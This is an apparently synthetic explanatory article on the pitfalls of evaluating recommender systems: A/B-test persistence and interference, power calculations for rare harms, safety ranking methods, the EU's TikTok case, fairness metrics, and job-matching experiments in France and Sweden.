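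Let $Y(h,f)$ be the average outcome for people whose past feed was $h$ and whose current feed is $f$, where 1 means algorithmic and 0 means chronological. The two tests measure

$$\text{switching on} = Y(0,1)-Y(0,0) \qquad\qquad \text{switching off} = Y(1,0)-Y(1,1).$$

If the algorithm raises the share of people who hold an opinion from 20% to 25%, and those people keep the opinion whichever feed they use later, then switching the algorithm on has an effect of 5 percentage points and switching it off has none. A researcher who tested only switching it off could wrongly conclude that the algorithm had never affected people's opinions.

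The X experiment does not fully establish this kind of persistence, because it did not switch the algorithm on and then off again for anyone. The evidence comes from comparing people who had chosen different feeds beforehand. Those with the chronological feed were slightly older, more often university graduates and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for these recorded differences did not change the conclusion, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute. They also did not randomise which accounts people followed, so these accounts are a plausible but unproven cause of the lasting opinions. A more direct test would switch the algorithm on for randomly chosen users of the chronological feed, then off again for half of them.

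A recommender can also prolong the effects of an intervention after the operator ends it. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describes a field experiment with a "sleep reminder" campaign on a short-video platform. The campaign was meant to reduce late-night use, but it increased late-night engagement by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and these effects lasted for weeks after it ended. Luo's explanation is that the campaign revealed strong demand for the content it promoted, and the recommender learned from the new data to keep serving that demand. An operator who stopped measuring when the campaign ended would have missed these lasting effects.

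### Why Meta's 2020 experiments found no change in attitudes

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on several experiments during the 2020 US election. One, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), moved consenting users of both platforms from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. But their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly over three months.

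*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a second experiment, with 23,377 Facebook users. Researchers left the algorithm on but reduced what these users saw from sources that shared their politics by about a third. This had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims.

These findings conflict with the X experiment less than they might seem to. Neither the X experiment nor Meta's chronological-feed experiment detected a change in political attitudes from switching an algorithm off, and neither found an effect on affective polarisation. The X experiment did find that switching an algorithm on changed opinions about policy and current events, but Meta's experiments did not test switching one on.

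Gauthier and colleagues suggest that persistence explains the lack of an effect at Meta. If Facebook's algorithm had already led people to follow certain sources, a chronological feed would still contain those sources' posts. This explanation fits the chronological-feed experiment better than the one on like-minded sources. If posts from like-minded sources were sustaining people's attitudes, removing a third of them might have had some effect. Attitudes could still have persisted for other reasons, such as habit or news from outside Facebook.

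Differences between the platforms could also explain the results. X's algorithm in 2023 promoted conservative posts to both Democrats and Republicans. Facebook's algorithmic feed in 2020 contained less political content than its chronological one. An experiment on either platform therefore provides little evidence about the other's algorithm, even if people respond to both in the same way.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed during the experiment, many of them poorly documented. Meta wanted to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using separate data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to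 untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during this period, and they argue that the emergency changes may account for much of the reported difference. The random assignment was still valid, but it compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that Facebook did not normally use. It is unclear how much this affected the results on attitudes.

The choice of measures probably matters as well, since people may change their view of a current event more easily than their loyalty to a party. But *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an experiment on X that reduced affective polarisation within ten days by moving down posts that expressed hostility between parties. That experiment targeted hostility specifically, whereas switching between X's two standard feeds changed many things at once.

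Persistence is a good explanation for why switching the algorithm on at X had a different effect from switching it off, but it hasn't been tested as an explanation for Meta's results. An experiment that introduced Facebook's algorithm to people who had never used it, and asked them about current events as well as party loyalty, would help distinguish persistence from the other explanations.

### When one group's gain is another's loss

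An A/B test can also mislead when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome, which is called interference. Suppose 200 people, randomly split into two halves, bid in 100 auctions with one winner each. If the site does nothing, each half wins 50. If the site emails reminders to one half, those people bid more often and win 60, leaving 40 for the other half.

The test shows a difference of 20 wins per 100 people. But if the site emailed everyone, the 200 people would still win 100 auctions between them, so the effect on wins would be zero, though sellers might benefit from higher bids. Half of the measured difference is a gain for the people who received reminders, and the other half is a loss for those who did not.

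An eBay email campaign helped its recipients win more auctions and made the control group lose more often, according to research by Blake and Coey cited in *A Bias Correction Approach for Interference in Ranking Experiments* (Goli, Lambrecht and Yoganarasimhan, 2022). Ignoring this interference could make the estimated effect wrong by a factor of two. Job seekers who compete for the same vacancies can displace one another in the same way.

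Interference can also distort a forecast without changing which system looks better. In an example from Goli and colleagues, two travellers use a site with three hotels, each with one room. Each traveller wants the hotel in first place with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4 and the third with probability 1/8, independently of the others. If both see the same order, at least one of them wants the top hotel with probability

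$$1-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2=\tfrac{3}{4},$$

which is 0.375 bookings per person. In a test where the other traveller sees the list in reverse, that traveller takes the room first with probability only 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16. The first traveller therefore books it with probability 1/2 × 15/16, or 0.469.

Across all three hotels, the test produces 0.781 bookings per person, compared with 0.711 when both travellers see the same order. The two rankings perform equally well in either case, so the comparison is correct. But an operator who used the test to forecast bookings after a full launch would overestimate them by about 10%.

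Systems in the same test can affect each other even without shortages. A system that ranks hotels by total bookings also counts bookings made by people using a rival system, so the rival can change its rankings. Hotels may also adjust their prices to the demand they see during the test, which depends on the rankings shown to every group.

### One correction and one alternative design

Goli and colleagues correct for interference by combining data from many past tests. In the three-hotel example, both rankings put the same hotel second. Its bookings were 0.219 per person in the test and would be the same after a full launch, because the competition for its room does not change. The researchers look for more cases like this, in which a hotel's position under the new ranking is close to its overall position across the rankings in a test. They then use these cases in a model to predict bookings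 if everyone had the new ranking.

The method assumes that a hotel's price and availability depend smoothly on its own overall ranking, and that its bookings do not depend on which other hotels are listed around it. The past tests must also include a suitable case for every hotel, or for one much like it. The method cannot evaluate an algorithm that no test has included.

Goli and colleagues applied the correction to an algorithm called Genesis on a hotel-booking site, using data from July 2014 to January 2015. In the second-to-last test, the uncorrected results overstated Genesis's clicks by 15.2% and its bookings by 28.5%. In the last test, when many more people used Genesis, they understated clicks by 3.4% and overstated bookings by 10.5%. Interference would produce this pattern, but the corrected figures are predictions, and the researchers could not compare them with a full launch because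 the site never gave Genesis to everyone during this period.

If a site tests a price cut by discounting randomly chosen hotels, some of their extra bookings come from the hotels without a discount, so comparing the two groups exaggerates the effect. Showing customers different prices for the same hotel would avoid this but could cause resentment. Instacart, a grocery delivery company, ended similar tests in December 2025 after public criticism.

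In *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking*, Habibi, Khanalizadeh and Ziaeian (2026) propose changing the order in which users see hotels instead. The site randomly divides hotels into a discounted group, an equally large regular-price group, and a buffer group, also at regular prices. Half of the users see the discounted hotels first, then the buffer, then the regular-price group. The other half see the reverse order. All users can book any hotel, and each hotel's price is the same for everyone, but the two groups of users differ in how much they notice the discounts.

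The design needs strong position bias and many relevant hotels for each search. It also assumes that a discount changes how much people book without changing how their attention declines down the list, and that rooms do not run out. In simulations based on Expedia data, it gave less biased and less variable estimates than randomising hotels alone. Habibi and colleagues have not shown that it works in a real market. It also tests prices, not ranking algorithms, and it would not help in the auction example, because bidders compete for a fixed number of items.

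An operator could instead assign whole cities to different versions, so that most competitors are in the same group. Goli and colleagues note that this requires enough separate markets, each with enough users, which many platforms don't have.

### How creators and sellers respond to ranking

In a test that randomises users, both groups choose from the same pool of posts or products. If 1% of a social network's users get a feed that favours careful reporting, publishers still depend on the old ranking for the other 99% of their audience, so they have little reason to write differently. They might change what they publish if everyone got the new feed, but the test cannot measure this.

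The same problem affects tests that remove ranking. *More on experimental equilibrium effects* (2023) describes a social media company that switched off its ranking algorithm for a small group of users. Those users spent less time on the site and scrolled past more posts. This seemed to show that ranking was valuable, but according to the article, publishers had adapted to the algorithm by posting in bulk and relying on it to pick out the best posts. If nobody's feed were ranked, publishers would have a reason to post less and choose more carefully. Milli and colleagues describe a similar limit of Meta's chronological-feed experiment, which could not measure how ranking changes what people write.

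In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that people learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to everyone. A feed could then do harm even if a few months of seeing it changed no one's beliefs. The commentary explains how small effects in experiments could coexist with large effects on the supply of information, but it does not measure the effects on supply.

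Mathematical models can show that such responses are possible. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) models creators who decide how often to post and compete for a fixed amount of traffic. In this model, a recommender that optimizes only for users' immediate satisfaction can discourage creators from posting, which later reduces users' engagement. The operator can balance immediate satisfaction against creators' output by adjusting how much the recommender explores. The model does not establish whether real creators respond this strongly.

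Stray and colleagues expect their alternative feeds to reduce polarisation more after a full launch, because creators would adapt to feeds that reward constructive posts. Their experiment could not test this. The effect could be weaker than they hope if creators learned to imitate the wording that the software recognises as compassionate or curious while remaining just as hostile.

Researchers usually measure creators' behaviour using changes that affect a whole platform. Garz and Szucs (2023) studied German newspapers around the time of Facebook's feed updates of December 2013 and August 2014, which aimed to show people more high-quality news. Stray and colleagues cite this work as evidence that creators change their behaviour in response to an algorithm. Platform-wide changes have no randomly chosen comparison group, so researchers have to separate the effect of an update from everything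 else that happened at the time.

Facebook changed its feed in January 2018 to promote "meaningful social interactions". Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that, by early 2019, publishers and political parties were asking whether the change rewarded negativity. Researchers found a shift in favour of Republican groups towards the end of 2018 but said they could not establish its cause without access to the algorithm. The questions from publishers and parties show that they had noticed a possible incentive, but don't show how much they changed their posts because of it.

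Sellers respond too, as the doctors on Haodf did when they received a badge. Zhan and colleagues could measure this response because they compared doctors. A test that showed the badge to a random half of patients would have missed much of it, because all patients face the same prices and the same shortage of free appointments, whether or not they see the badge. A platform could randomise which doctors receive badges, but doctors compete for patients, so a badge for one could reduce demand for another and bias the comparison.

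## How average results hide rare and severe harm

A new version of a recommender can improve the average experience while seriously harming a few people. A/B tests usually report averages, and a harm that affects one person in several thousand barely changes those averages. An operator can count the severe cases separately, but even a large test may contain too few to tell a real increase from chance.

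### Too few cases to detect a doubling

Suppose a video site tests a new version of its recommender, with 100,000 people in each group. Users rate their experience out of 10, with an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 2. The new version raises nearly everyone's rating by 0.02. It also leads to ten additional severe events, such as self-harm after a long run of distressing videos, and those ten people's ratings fall from 7 to 0. The gains add up to about 2,000 points and the losses to 70, so the average rises by 0.019, which is a statistically significant improvement in groups this large.

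The severe events have doubled, from 1 to 2 per 10,000 people. The expected counts are 10 in the control group and 20 in the other. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives

$$z = \frac{20-10}{\sqrt{20+10}} \approx 1.8.$$

An operator who saw exactly these counts would report no significant increase, because the test statistic is below 1.96, the usual 5% threshold. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a slight fall in the rate to a more than fourfold rise.

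Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Here it is about 45%, so the test would miss a true doubling more often than not. To raise the power to 80%, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(p_1+p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.0003}{0.0001^2} \approx 235{,}000$$

people, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. If the event were ten times rarer, each group would need about 2.35 million. Missing the effect could be very costly, because launching the new version to 100 million people would cause about 10,000 more severe events over a period as long as the test.

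A test with no severe events is also weak evidence of safety. If none occur among 10,000 people, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 10,000.

Larger tests detect rare harm more reliably but expose more people to it. Suppose a safety feature halves the rate of severe events from 2 to 1 per 10,000 people. In a test with 235,000 people per group, the group without the feature would have about 47 severe events, roughly half of which the feature would have prevented.

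*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) describes such a test at TikTok. According to an internal review obtained by Bloomberg, TikTok left about 10% of its users without changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 was in that control group. A single death cannot establish whether the changes would have prevented it, but the case shows that testing a protection can leave the control group exposed to serious harm.

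A test needs fewer people if it tracks a more common warning sign. If 1% of users normally watch more than 20 sad videos in a row, the original test could detect a rise to 1.1%. But researchers would need separate evidence that such runs lead to harm.

### Subgroups, severity weights and limits

Reporting results for subgroups can reveal a harm that is common within a small part of the population. Suppose a new feed gives 99% of users one more minute of sleep a night, but the heaviest 1% of users lose 30 minutes. Average sleep rises by 0.69 minutes. If sleep has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, a test with 100,000 people per group would show a significant gain. Among the 1,000 heaviest users in each group, the loss would be unmistakable, with a $z$ of about 11.

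Analyzing subgroups helps less when events are rare. If all the severe events in the first example happened among 1,000 high-risk people per group, the counts would still be 10 and 20, so the result would be just as inconclusive. A test that recruited only high-risk people would need about 2,300 per group for 80% power, compared with 235,000 if it recruited from all users.

To do this, the operator has to know who is at high risk, which can be hard because health records are sensitive and children may lie about their age. Testers should also choose the subgroups in advance, because with 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 64%.

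A second approach is to give severe outcomes more weight. This requires records of each kind of harm and a judgement of how bad each one is. In the first example, the new version would score worse only if each severe event counted for more than 200 points, because ten events must outweigh a gain of 2,000 points.

In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) apply much smaller weights to bias in language models. They weight tests of medical, legal, recruitment and mental-health uses at 3; education, recommendation and translation at 2; and news summaries and chatbots at 1. Their recommendation test ranks films. They say medical translation would belong in the top tier, and by the same reasoning so would software that recommends medicines.

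They report that weighting lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 60.3 to 47.5 out of 100. However, the plain average of the model's 12 published test scores is 48.6, and it ranks fifth of eight models with or without weights, so the weights seem to matter much less than the paper suggests. GPT-4.1 scored only 0.10 out of 1 on one mental-health test, and even the weighted average partly hides this failure because the model did better on other tests.

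A limit on harm prevents gains elsewhere from compensating for severe events. Under such a limit, an operator might launch a new version only if the data rule out an increase of more than 0.5 severe events per 10,000 people. In the first example, the confidence interval includes increases of up to 2 per 10,000, so the operator would not launch. This rule requires very large groups and reliable counts of severe events. Even if the new version were no more dangerous than the old one, each group would need about 630,000 people for the new version to have an 80% chance of passing.

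### Recommendations to people at risk of suicide

Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, describes two Amnesty International studies of TikTok's main feed that documented how children who engage with videos about mental health can be drawn into a stream of depressive and suicidal content. A system trained on engagement can learn from a vulnerable person's viewing to show them more of the same.

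*First, do no harm* (Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues, 2026) proposes RankAid, a method that adjusts the ranking for people in crisis. It represents a person's vulnerability as a number $v$ from 0 (stable) to 1 (extreme crisis). The researchers assume that another tool will supply this number, for instance by analysing what the person writes.

Each item has a predicted relevance $r$, a risk score $\rho$ and a score $\tau$ for its potential to comfort or calm someone, all between 0 and 1. The new ranking score is

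$$s = \max(0,\; r - \alpha v\rho + \beta v\tau),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the penalty and the bonus. Both were 0.2 in the main experiment. For a stable person, the ranking stays the same.

The thriller *Copycat* has a risk score of 0.70 and a comfort score of 0.30, while *Toy Story* has 0.05 and 0.85. If someone's predicted relevance is 0.80 for *Copycat* and 0.65 for *Toy Story*, *Copycat* ranks first when their vulnerability, $v$, is 0. At $v = 1$, *Toy Story* ranks first, with a score of 0.81 against 0.72 for *Copycat*. The order changes at about $v = 0.63$.

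The researchers tested RankAid in a simulation with MovieLens ratings. A language model labelled 3,882 films as harmful, neutral or therapeutic from their titles, genres and plot summaries. The researchers then raised every simulated user's vulnerability from 0 to 1 and recorded which films appeared in the top ten.

| Vulnerability | nDCG | Harmful films | Therapeutic films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.220 | 9.2% | 53.2% |
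| 0.56 | 0.162 | 0% | 93.8% |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0% | 97.0% |

nDCG fell by 32% at maximum vulnerability, though Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as slight. The loss may well be acceptable, since nDCG does not measure whether a film is good for someone in a crisis.

The simulation is not evidence that RankAid protects anyone, because it involved no people in crisis and the same language model supplied both the scores that changed the ranking and the labels that measured its success. If the labels are right, the fall in harmful films shows that the formula works as designed. The simulation did not test whether a person in crisis would feel better after seeing *Toy Story* recommended.

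The method also depends on finding the people who need it. Suppose 1,000 of a site's million users are in crisis, and a detection tool identifies 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 people in crisis and miss 100, who would get no protection. It would also flag 9,990 people who are not in crisis. They would get a less relevant list of films, and the site would have an incorrect guess about their mental health on file.

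### Why a fixed penalty can fail

A simpler safeguard subtracts the same penalty from every harmful item's score for all users. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues cite a mathematical model in which such penalties can fail, or even increase long-term harm, when people's preferences change.

A penalty can stop working as a harmful video's appeal to a user grows. Suppose a video about self-harm has a predicted appeal of 0.50 to one user and a harmless video has 0.45. A penalty of 0.20 lowers the self-harm video to 0.30, so the harmless video ranks higher. But the user also sees similar material through friends and searches, and the self-harm video's appeal to them rises by 0.04 a week. In the fourth week it reaches 0.66, or 0.46 after the penalty, so the self-harm video moves into first place, and it will stay there if watching it increases its appeal further.

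The penalty could increase harm if it applied only to explicit videos. The system might replace them with milder videos about despair, which carry no penalty but increase the person's interest in the explicit ones. A test in the first week would record fewer harmful recommendations but miss this growing interest.

RankAid's penalty grows with a person's vulnerability, but it can never exceed $\alpha$. The simulation kept each person's film preferences fixed, so it did not test whether the protection would last if those preferences changed. Operators could regularly check actual exposure and strengthen the penalty when exposure rises, or they could exclude the most dangerous items.

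### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for keeping the average rate of an error below a chosen limit. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) use it in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* to limit unwanted recommendations, which they define as items that people flag after seeing them.

One study analyzed the KuaiRand data from the video app Kuaishou, where people can tap "Do not recommend" or "Report". About 29% of users did so at least once in a month. Even among the 7,601 such users in the final analysis, 60% flagged no more than one video in a thousand. People watched similar shares of flagged and unflagged videos, so an operator could not rely on viewing time to find the unwanted ones. About 8% of the users later saw a video again after flagging it.

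The method filters out videos whose predicted relevance falls below a threshold $\lambda$. To avoid leaving gaps in the list, it adds videos that the person has already watched without flagging. Engineers choose the threshold using $n$ calibration users, whose flags they already know. If $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the average share of unwanted items in these users' lists, they choose the lowest threshold that satisfies

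$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \leq \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is now the limit on the average risk. The second term allows for one more user whose whole list is unwanted. With 999 calibration users and a limit of 5%, the average share in their lists must be no more than about 4.9%.

For any ranking model, the expected share of unwanted items for a new user is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$, provided that new users resemble the calibration users and that a stricter threshold never increases the risk. A sudden trend for dangerous videos, or a change in people's preferences, could make new users differ from the calibration users.

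The guarantee limits an average over people, so it does not protect each person. If 10,000 people each get ten recommendations, the average is 1% whether 1,000 people get one unwanted video each or 100 people get ten each and everyone else gets none. A 1% limit allows both outcomes, but the second could be far more dangerous. Engineers could calibrate the method separately for minors, but that would limit only the average for minors, not the rate for each child.

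Very low limits also need a lot of data. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration users, and with exactly that number, none of their lists could contain an unwanted item. The method controls only the content people flag. De Toni and colleagues stress that unwanted and harmful content are different, and someone in crisis may keep watching harmful videos without flagging any.

### The European Commission's case against TikTok

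The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and effectively reduce the risks their services create. These include risks to users' mental well-being and to minors (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026, *Addictive design on online platforms*). The European Commission began investigating TikTok under this law in February 2024.

In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (6 February 2026), the Commission alleged that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm that its infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender could cause. The Commission said TikTok's assessment disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

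These indicators can reveal problems that an average hides. Negreiro and Anaç put average use at 137 minutes a day. At the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026*, a spokesperson said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok. An hour at 2 a.m. also adds as much to total viewing time as an hour in the afternoon, although it is more likely to reduce a child's sleep. The recommender may not be the cause of heavy night-time use, however, since some children may open the app because they already sleep badly.

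TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

On 6 November, the Commission issued another preliminary finding, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, on repeated recommendations of videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image. Martin writes that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm came from repetition. A safety test that judged each video separately would have passed them all. TikTok rejected this finding too, calling it "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*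 (2026).

TikTok's 2025 risk report illustrates how combining results can hide a problem. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the report discusses minors and adults separately but gives one set of ratings to a broad category of "Online Engagement Risks". TikTok rates this risk as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. The evidence for the lower rating includes the number of rule-breaking videos that TikTok removed. But TikTok's main safeguard against repetition, which spreads out similar videos, applies to videos that follow the rules, so the number of removals doesn't show whether someone still gets many videos on the same theme.

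By early December 2026, the European Commission had not announced a final decision in the case. Its 30 November summary still described TikTok as "preliminarily found in breach" (European Commission, 2026). If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

### When a fairness score misleads

Fairness measures are meant to reveal unequal treatment that an overall average hides. Some compare recommendation quality across users, and others compare exposure across items.

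A fairness score that measures only the gap between groups can improve even when every group is worse off. Suppose a job recommender has an nDCG of 0.50 for younger people and 0.30 for older people, and a new version scores 0.25 for both. The gap falls from 0.20 to zero, although both groups get worse recommendations. Similarly, if a severe harm is equally common in both groups and its rate doubles in each, the gap in harm rates stays at zero.

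Group averages can also hide differences within a group. If women and men both have an average nDCG of 0.40, the gap between the groups is zero, even when half the women have 0.80 and the other half get nothing relevant.

In *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Rampisela (2025) finds that researchers often adopt fairness measures without checking which recommendations would produce the best and worst scores. Some measures are undefined in certain cases because they require division by zero, and others have a theoretical best score that is impossible to reach.

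The Gini coefficient has this last problem when there are more items than places to show them. Suppose 1,000 job seekers each see five vacancies from a catalogue of 100,000. The most equal result possible shows 5,000 vacancies once each and omits the other 95,000, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.95. An operator who knew only that the scale runs from 0 to 1 would conclude that the system was extremely unfair, even though no system could do better with so few places.

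Other measures err in the opposite direction, and Rampisela calls one "always-fair". A score could have this flaw if it checked whether each vacancy had received its equal share of the displays, rounded down to a whole number. In the same example, 5,000 displays divided among 100,000 vacancies is 0.05 each, which rounds down to zero. Every vacancy passes, so the system gets a perfect score even if all 1,000 people see the same five jobs.

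## Job and school recommendations when places are limited

If 1,000 job seekers all see the same five vacancies, and each employer hires one person, at least 995 of them will have to look elsewhere. Unlike a film, a job or a school place can go to only one person. A useful recommendation must therefore be for something the person wants and can get, and their chance of getting it depends partly on how many other people receive the same recommendation.

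### The value of a vacancy to a job seeker

In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) used a model of job search to compare recommenders that they tested with France's public employment service. In the model, a job seeker looks at one vacancy at a time and decides whether to apply. Applying takes effort and rejection is unpleasant, so a job that is hard to get must be more attractive to be worth an application.

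Let $p$ be the chance that an application leads to a hire. Let $D$ be the job's utility, meaning how much the person would benefit from it, minus the lowest utility that would make applying worthwhile. People's tastes also vary in ways that the recommender cannot observe, and $s$ is the spread of this variation. The value of showing someone the vacancy is then

$$V = p\,s\,\log\left(1+e^{D/s}\right),$$

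and the probability that they apply is $1/(1+e^{-D/s})$. The value equals the probability of applying, times the chance that the application succeeds, times the average gain from the job among people who apply. The table gives four examples with $s = 1$. Expected hires are the application rate multiplied by $p$.

| Vacancy | $p$ | $D$ | Application rate | Expected hires | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
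| 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.030 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.037 | 0.066 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.055 |

Vacancy 1 attracts more applications than vacancy 2 but is worth less to an applicant, because an application for it is only a third as likely to succeed. A system trained on applications would wrongly rank vacancy 1 above vacancy 2. This is an example of the inversion problem, since an application shows that applying seemed worthwhile but not how much the person stood to gain.

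Ranking by expected hires can also go wrong. It puts vacancy 4 ahead of vacancy 3, although vacancy 3 has the higher value because its applicants gain more from getting the job. Such reversals should be rare in practice, because real application rates are much lower than in these examples. If only 0.4% of people apply, the value is 0.2% higher than expected hires, and the two rankings are almost the same.

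The model assumes that job seekers know their chances. If they are too optimistic about a job, they will apply more often than they should, and an analyst who infers $D$ from their applications will overestimate the job's value.

### Two French experiments comparing recommenders

Bied and colleagues ran their first experiment in March 2022 in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region. Each of the 18,947 participants followed an emailed link to ten vacancies chosen by one of five systems. U-rec scored how well a vacancy fitted the person's stated search criteria, such as occupation, skills, distance and pay. Vadore.0 was a neural network trained on past hires. The other three systems started with vacancies that U-rec or Vadore.0 ranked highly. Each kept a different share of them (the top quarter, half or three-quarters by predicted chance of hiring) and ordered those by fit with the person's criteria.

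U-rec and Vadore.0 made very different recommendations. For job seekers in transport and logistics, the median chance of success was 2% for U-rec's top vacancy and 6% for Vadore.0's. In an offline test, Vadore.0 ranked the job a person eventually got in its top 100 about 57.5% of the time, compared with about 5% for U-rec.

The differences in the live test were far smaller. People clicked on 4.2% of U-rec's recommendations and applied for 0.46%. Vadore.0 raised the click rate by 0.46 percentage points, or about a tenth, and the application rate by 0.07 points, an increase that was significant only at the 10% level. The offline test scored Vadore.0 on predicting past hires, the task its engineers had trained it for, so its large lead there was weak evidence of how people would respond.

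The system that kept the top half by predicted hiring had the highest click rate, 0.64 points above U-rec's. Participants also rated it highest. The recommendations led to only three hires, too few to compare the systems.

The second experiment, in June 2023, tested six systems with 30,973 participants. One system was trained to predict applications. Another, Vadore.2, predicted hires but also used predicted applications and the person's search criteria. The first three columns of results show differences from U-rec because the paper gives inconsistent figures for U-rec's own rates.

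| System | Clicks (percentage points) | Applications (percentage points) | Hires per 10,000 recommendations | Estimated value (× 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-rec | – | – | – | 0.32 |
| XGBoost (predicts hires by another method) | +1.00 | +0.22 | +1.01 | 0.83 |
| Vadore.0 | +0.75 | +0.09 | +0.02 | 0.85 |
| Mixture of Vadore.2 and U-rec | +1.14 | +0.22 | +1.06 | 0.99 |
| Application-based | +1.28 | +0.38 | +0.73 | 1.12 |
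| Vadore.2 | +1.17 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 1.22 |

According to Bied and colleagues, the application-based system and Vadore.2 had roughly twice the application rate of U-rec. None of the differences in hires was significant at the 5% level.

The researchers estimated value by predicting each vacancy's chances of attracting an application and of leading to a hire, then putting these into the formula. They also identified the ten vacancies with the highest estimated value for each person, and these ideal lists had an average value of 1.35. The application-based system reached 83% of this and Vadore.2 reached 91%, so the researchers describe the loss from ranking by applications as modest. They caution that the loss could be larger where recommendations affect how often people apply more strongly.

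The data support part of the model, since people applied more often when a vacancy fitted their criteria better and when their predicted chance of success was higher. The value estimates are less certain, because the hiring predictions come from only 1,752 applications, few of which succeeded. The model predicts nearly four times as many hires from Vadore.2 as from U-rec, but the two had almost the same hiring rate in the experiment. The margin of error is wide enough to include the predicted gain, so confirming that Vadore.2 is close to the best possible system would require a much larger test.

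Every participant in both experiments received recommendations, so the results can show which system attracted more clicks or applications, but not whether any of the systems helped people find work. Someone hired through a recommendation might have found a similar job without it.

### How congestion changes the best recommendation

The value formula treats each job seeker separately, so a vacancy it ranks highest can stop being the best choice once a site recommends it to many people. Suppose a site recommends vacancy 2 so widely that three times as many people apply, and the employer still hires one person. The chance of success falls from 0.06 to 0.02. Even if $D$ stays the same, the value falls from 0.042 to 0.014, which is less than the value of vacancy 1.

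Congestion can also leave jobs unfilled. Suppose two job seekers could each get either of two jobs if nobody else applied, and both slightly prefer the first. A system that ranks jobs separately for each person puts the first job at the top of both lists. If both people apply only for that job, one is hired and the second job stays empty. Recommending the second job to one of them would fill both, but an offline test that scored each person's list separately would give the original recommendations a higher score.

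If other applicants would have filled both jobs anyway, spreading job seekers across them changes who gets hired but not how many. When one job seeker gets a job this way, another misses out, which is a form of interference called displacement.

### Recommendations on Sweden's public job board

*How can AI improve search and matching?* (Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, 2023) reports preliminary results from an experiment on Platsbanken, the job board of Sweden's public employment service. From April 2021 to March 2022, a recommender suggested vacancies that people with similar click histories had clicked on. To limit congestion, it left out vacancies with more than 200 clicks in the previous 30 days, about 15% of the total.

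The experiment covered 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies. The researchers randomly chose half of the users to see recommendations and half of the vacancies to appear in them. They then analyzed people registered with the employment service in detail, using 59 million pairs of a person and a vacancy the system had selected for them. Only about a quarter of these pairs could appear on the site as recommendations, because both the person and the vacancy had to be in the treatment group.

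Recommendations mainly changed which jobs people considered. Users who saw recommendations clicked on the recommended vacancies 44% more often and applied for them 31% more often than the control group. Their total clicks rose by only 0.4%, and their total applications did not change significantly.

In an experiment with about 245,000 registered job seekers, people who saw recommendations were 0.4 percentage points more likely than the control group to have some earnings between the month after they entered the experiment and June 2022. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the control group's rate of 60.5%. This is stronger evidence of a benefit than either of Bied and colleagues' experiments could provide, because the control group received no recommendations.

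The researchers randomised the vacancies as well as the users, which allowed them to look for congestion. People in the control group saw no recommendations, so they applied equally often for vacancies that the site recommended to others and vacancies that it didn't. But they were 1.5% less likely to end up working for the employer if the site recommended the vacancy to others, which suggests that they faced more competition.

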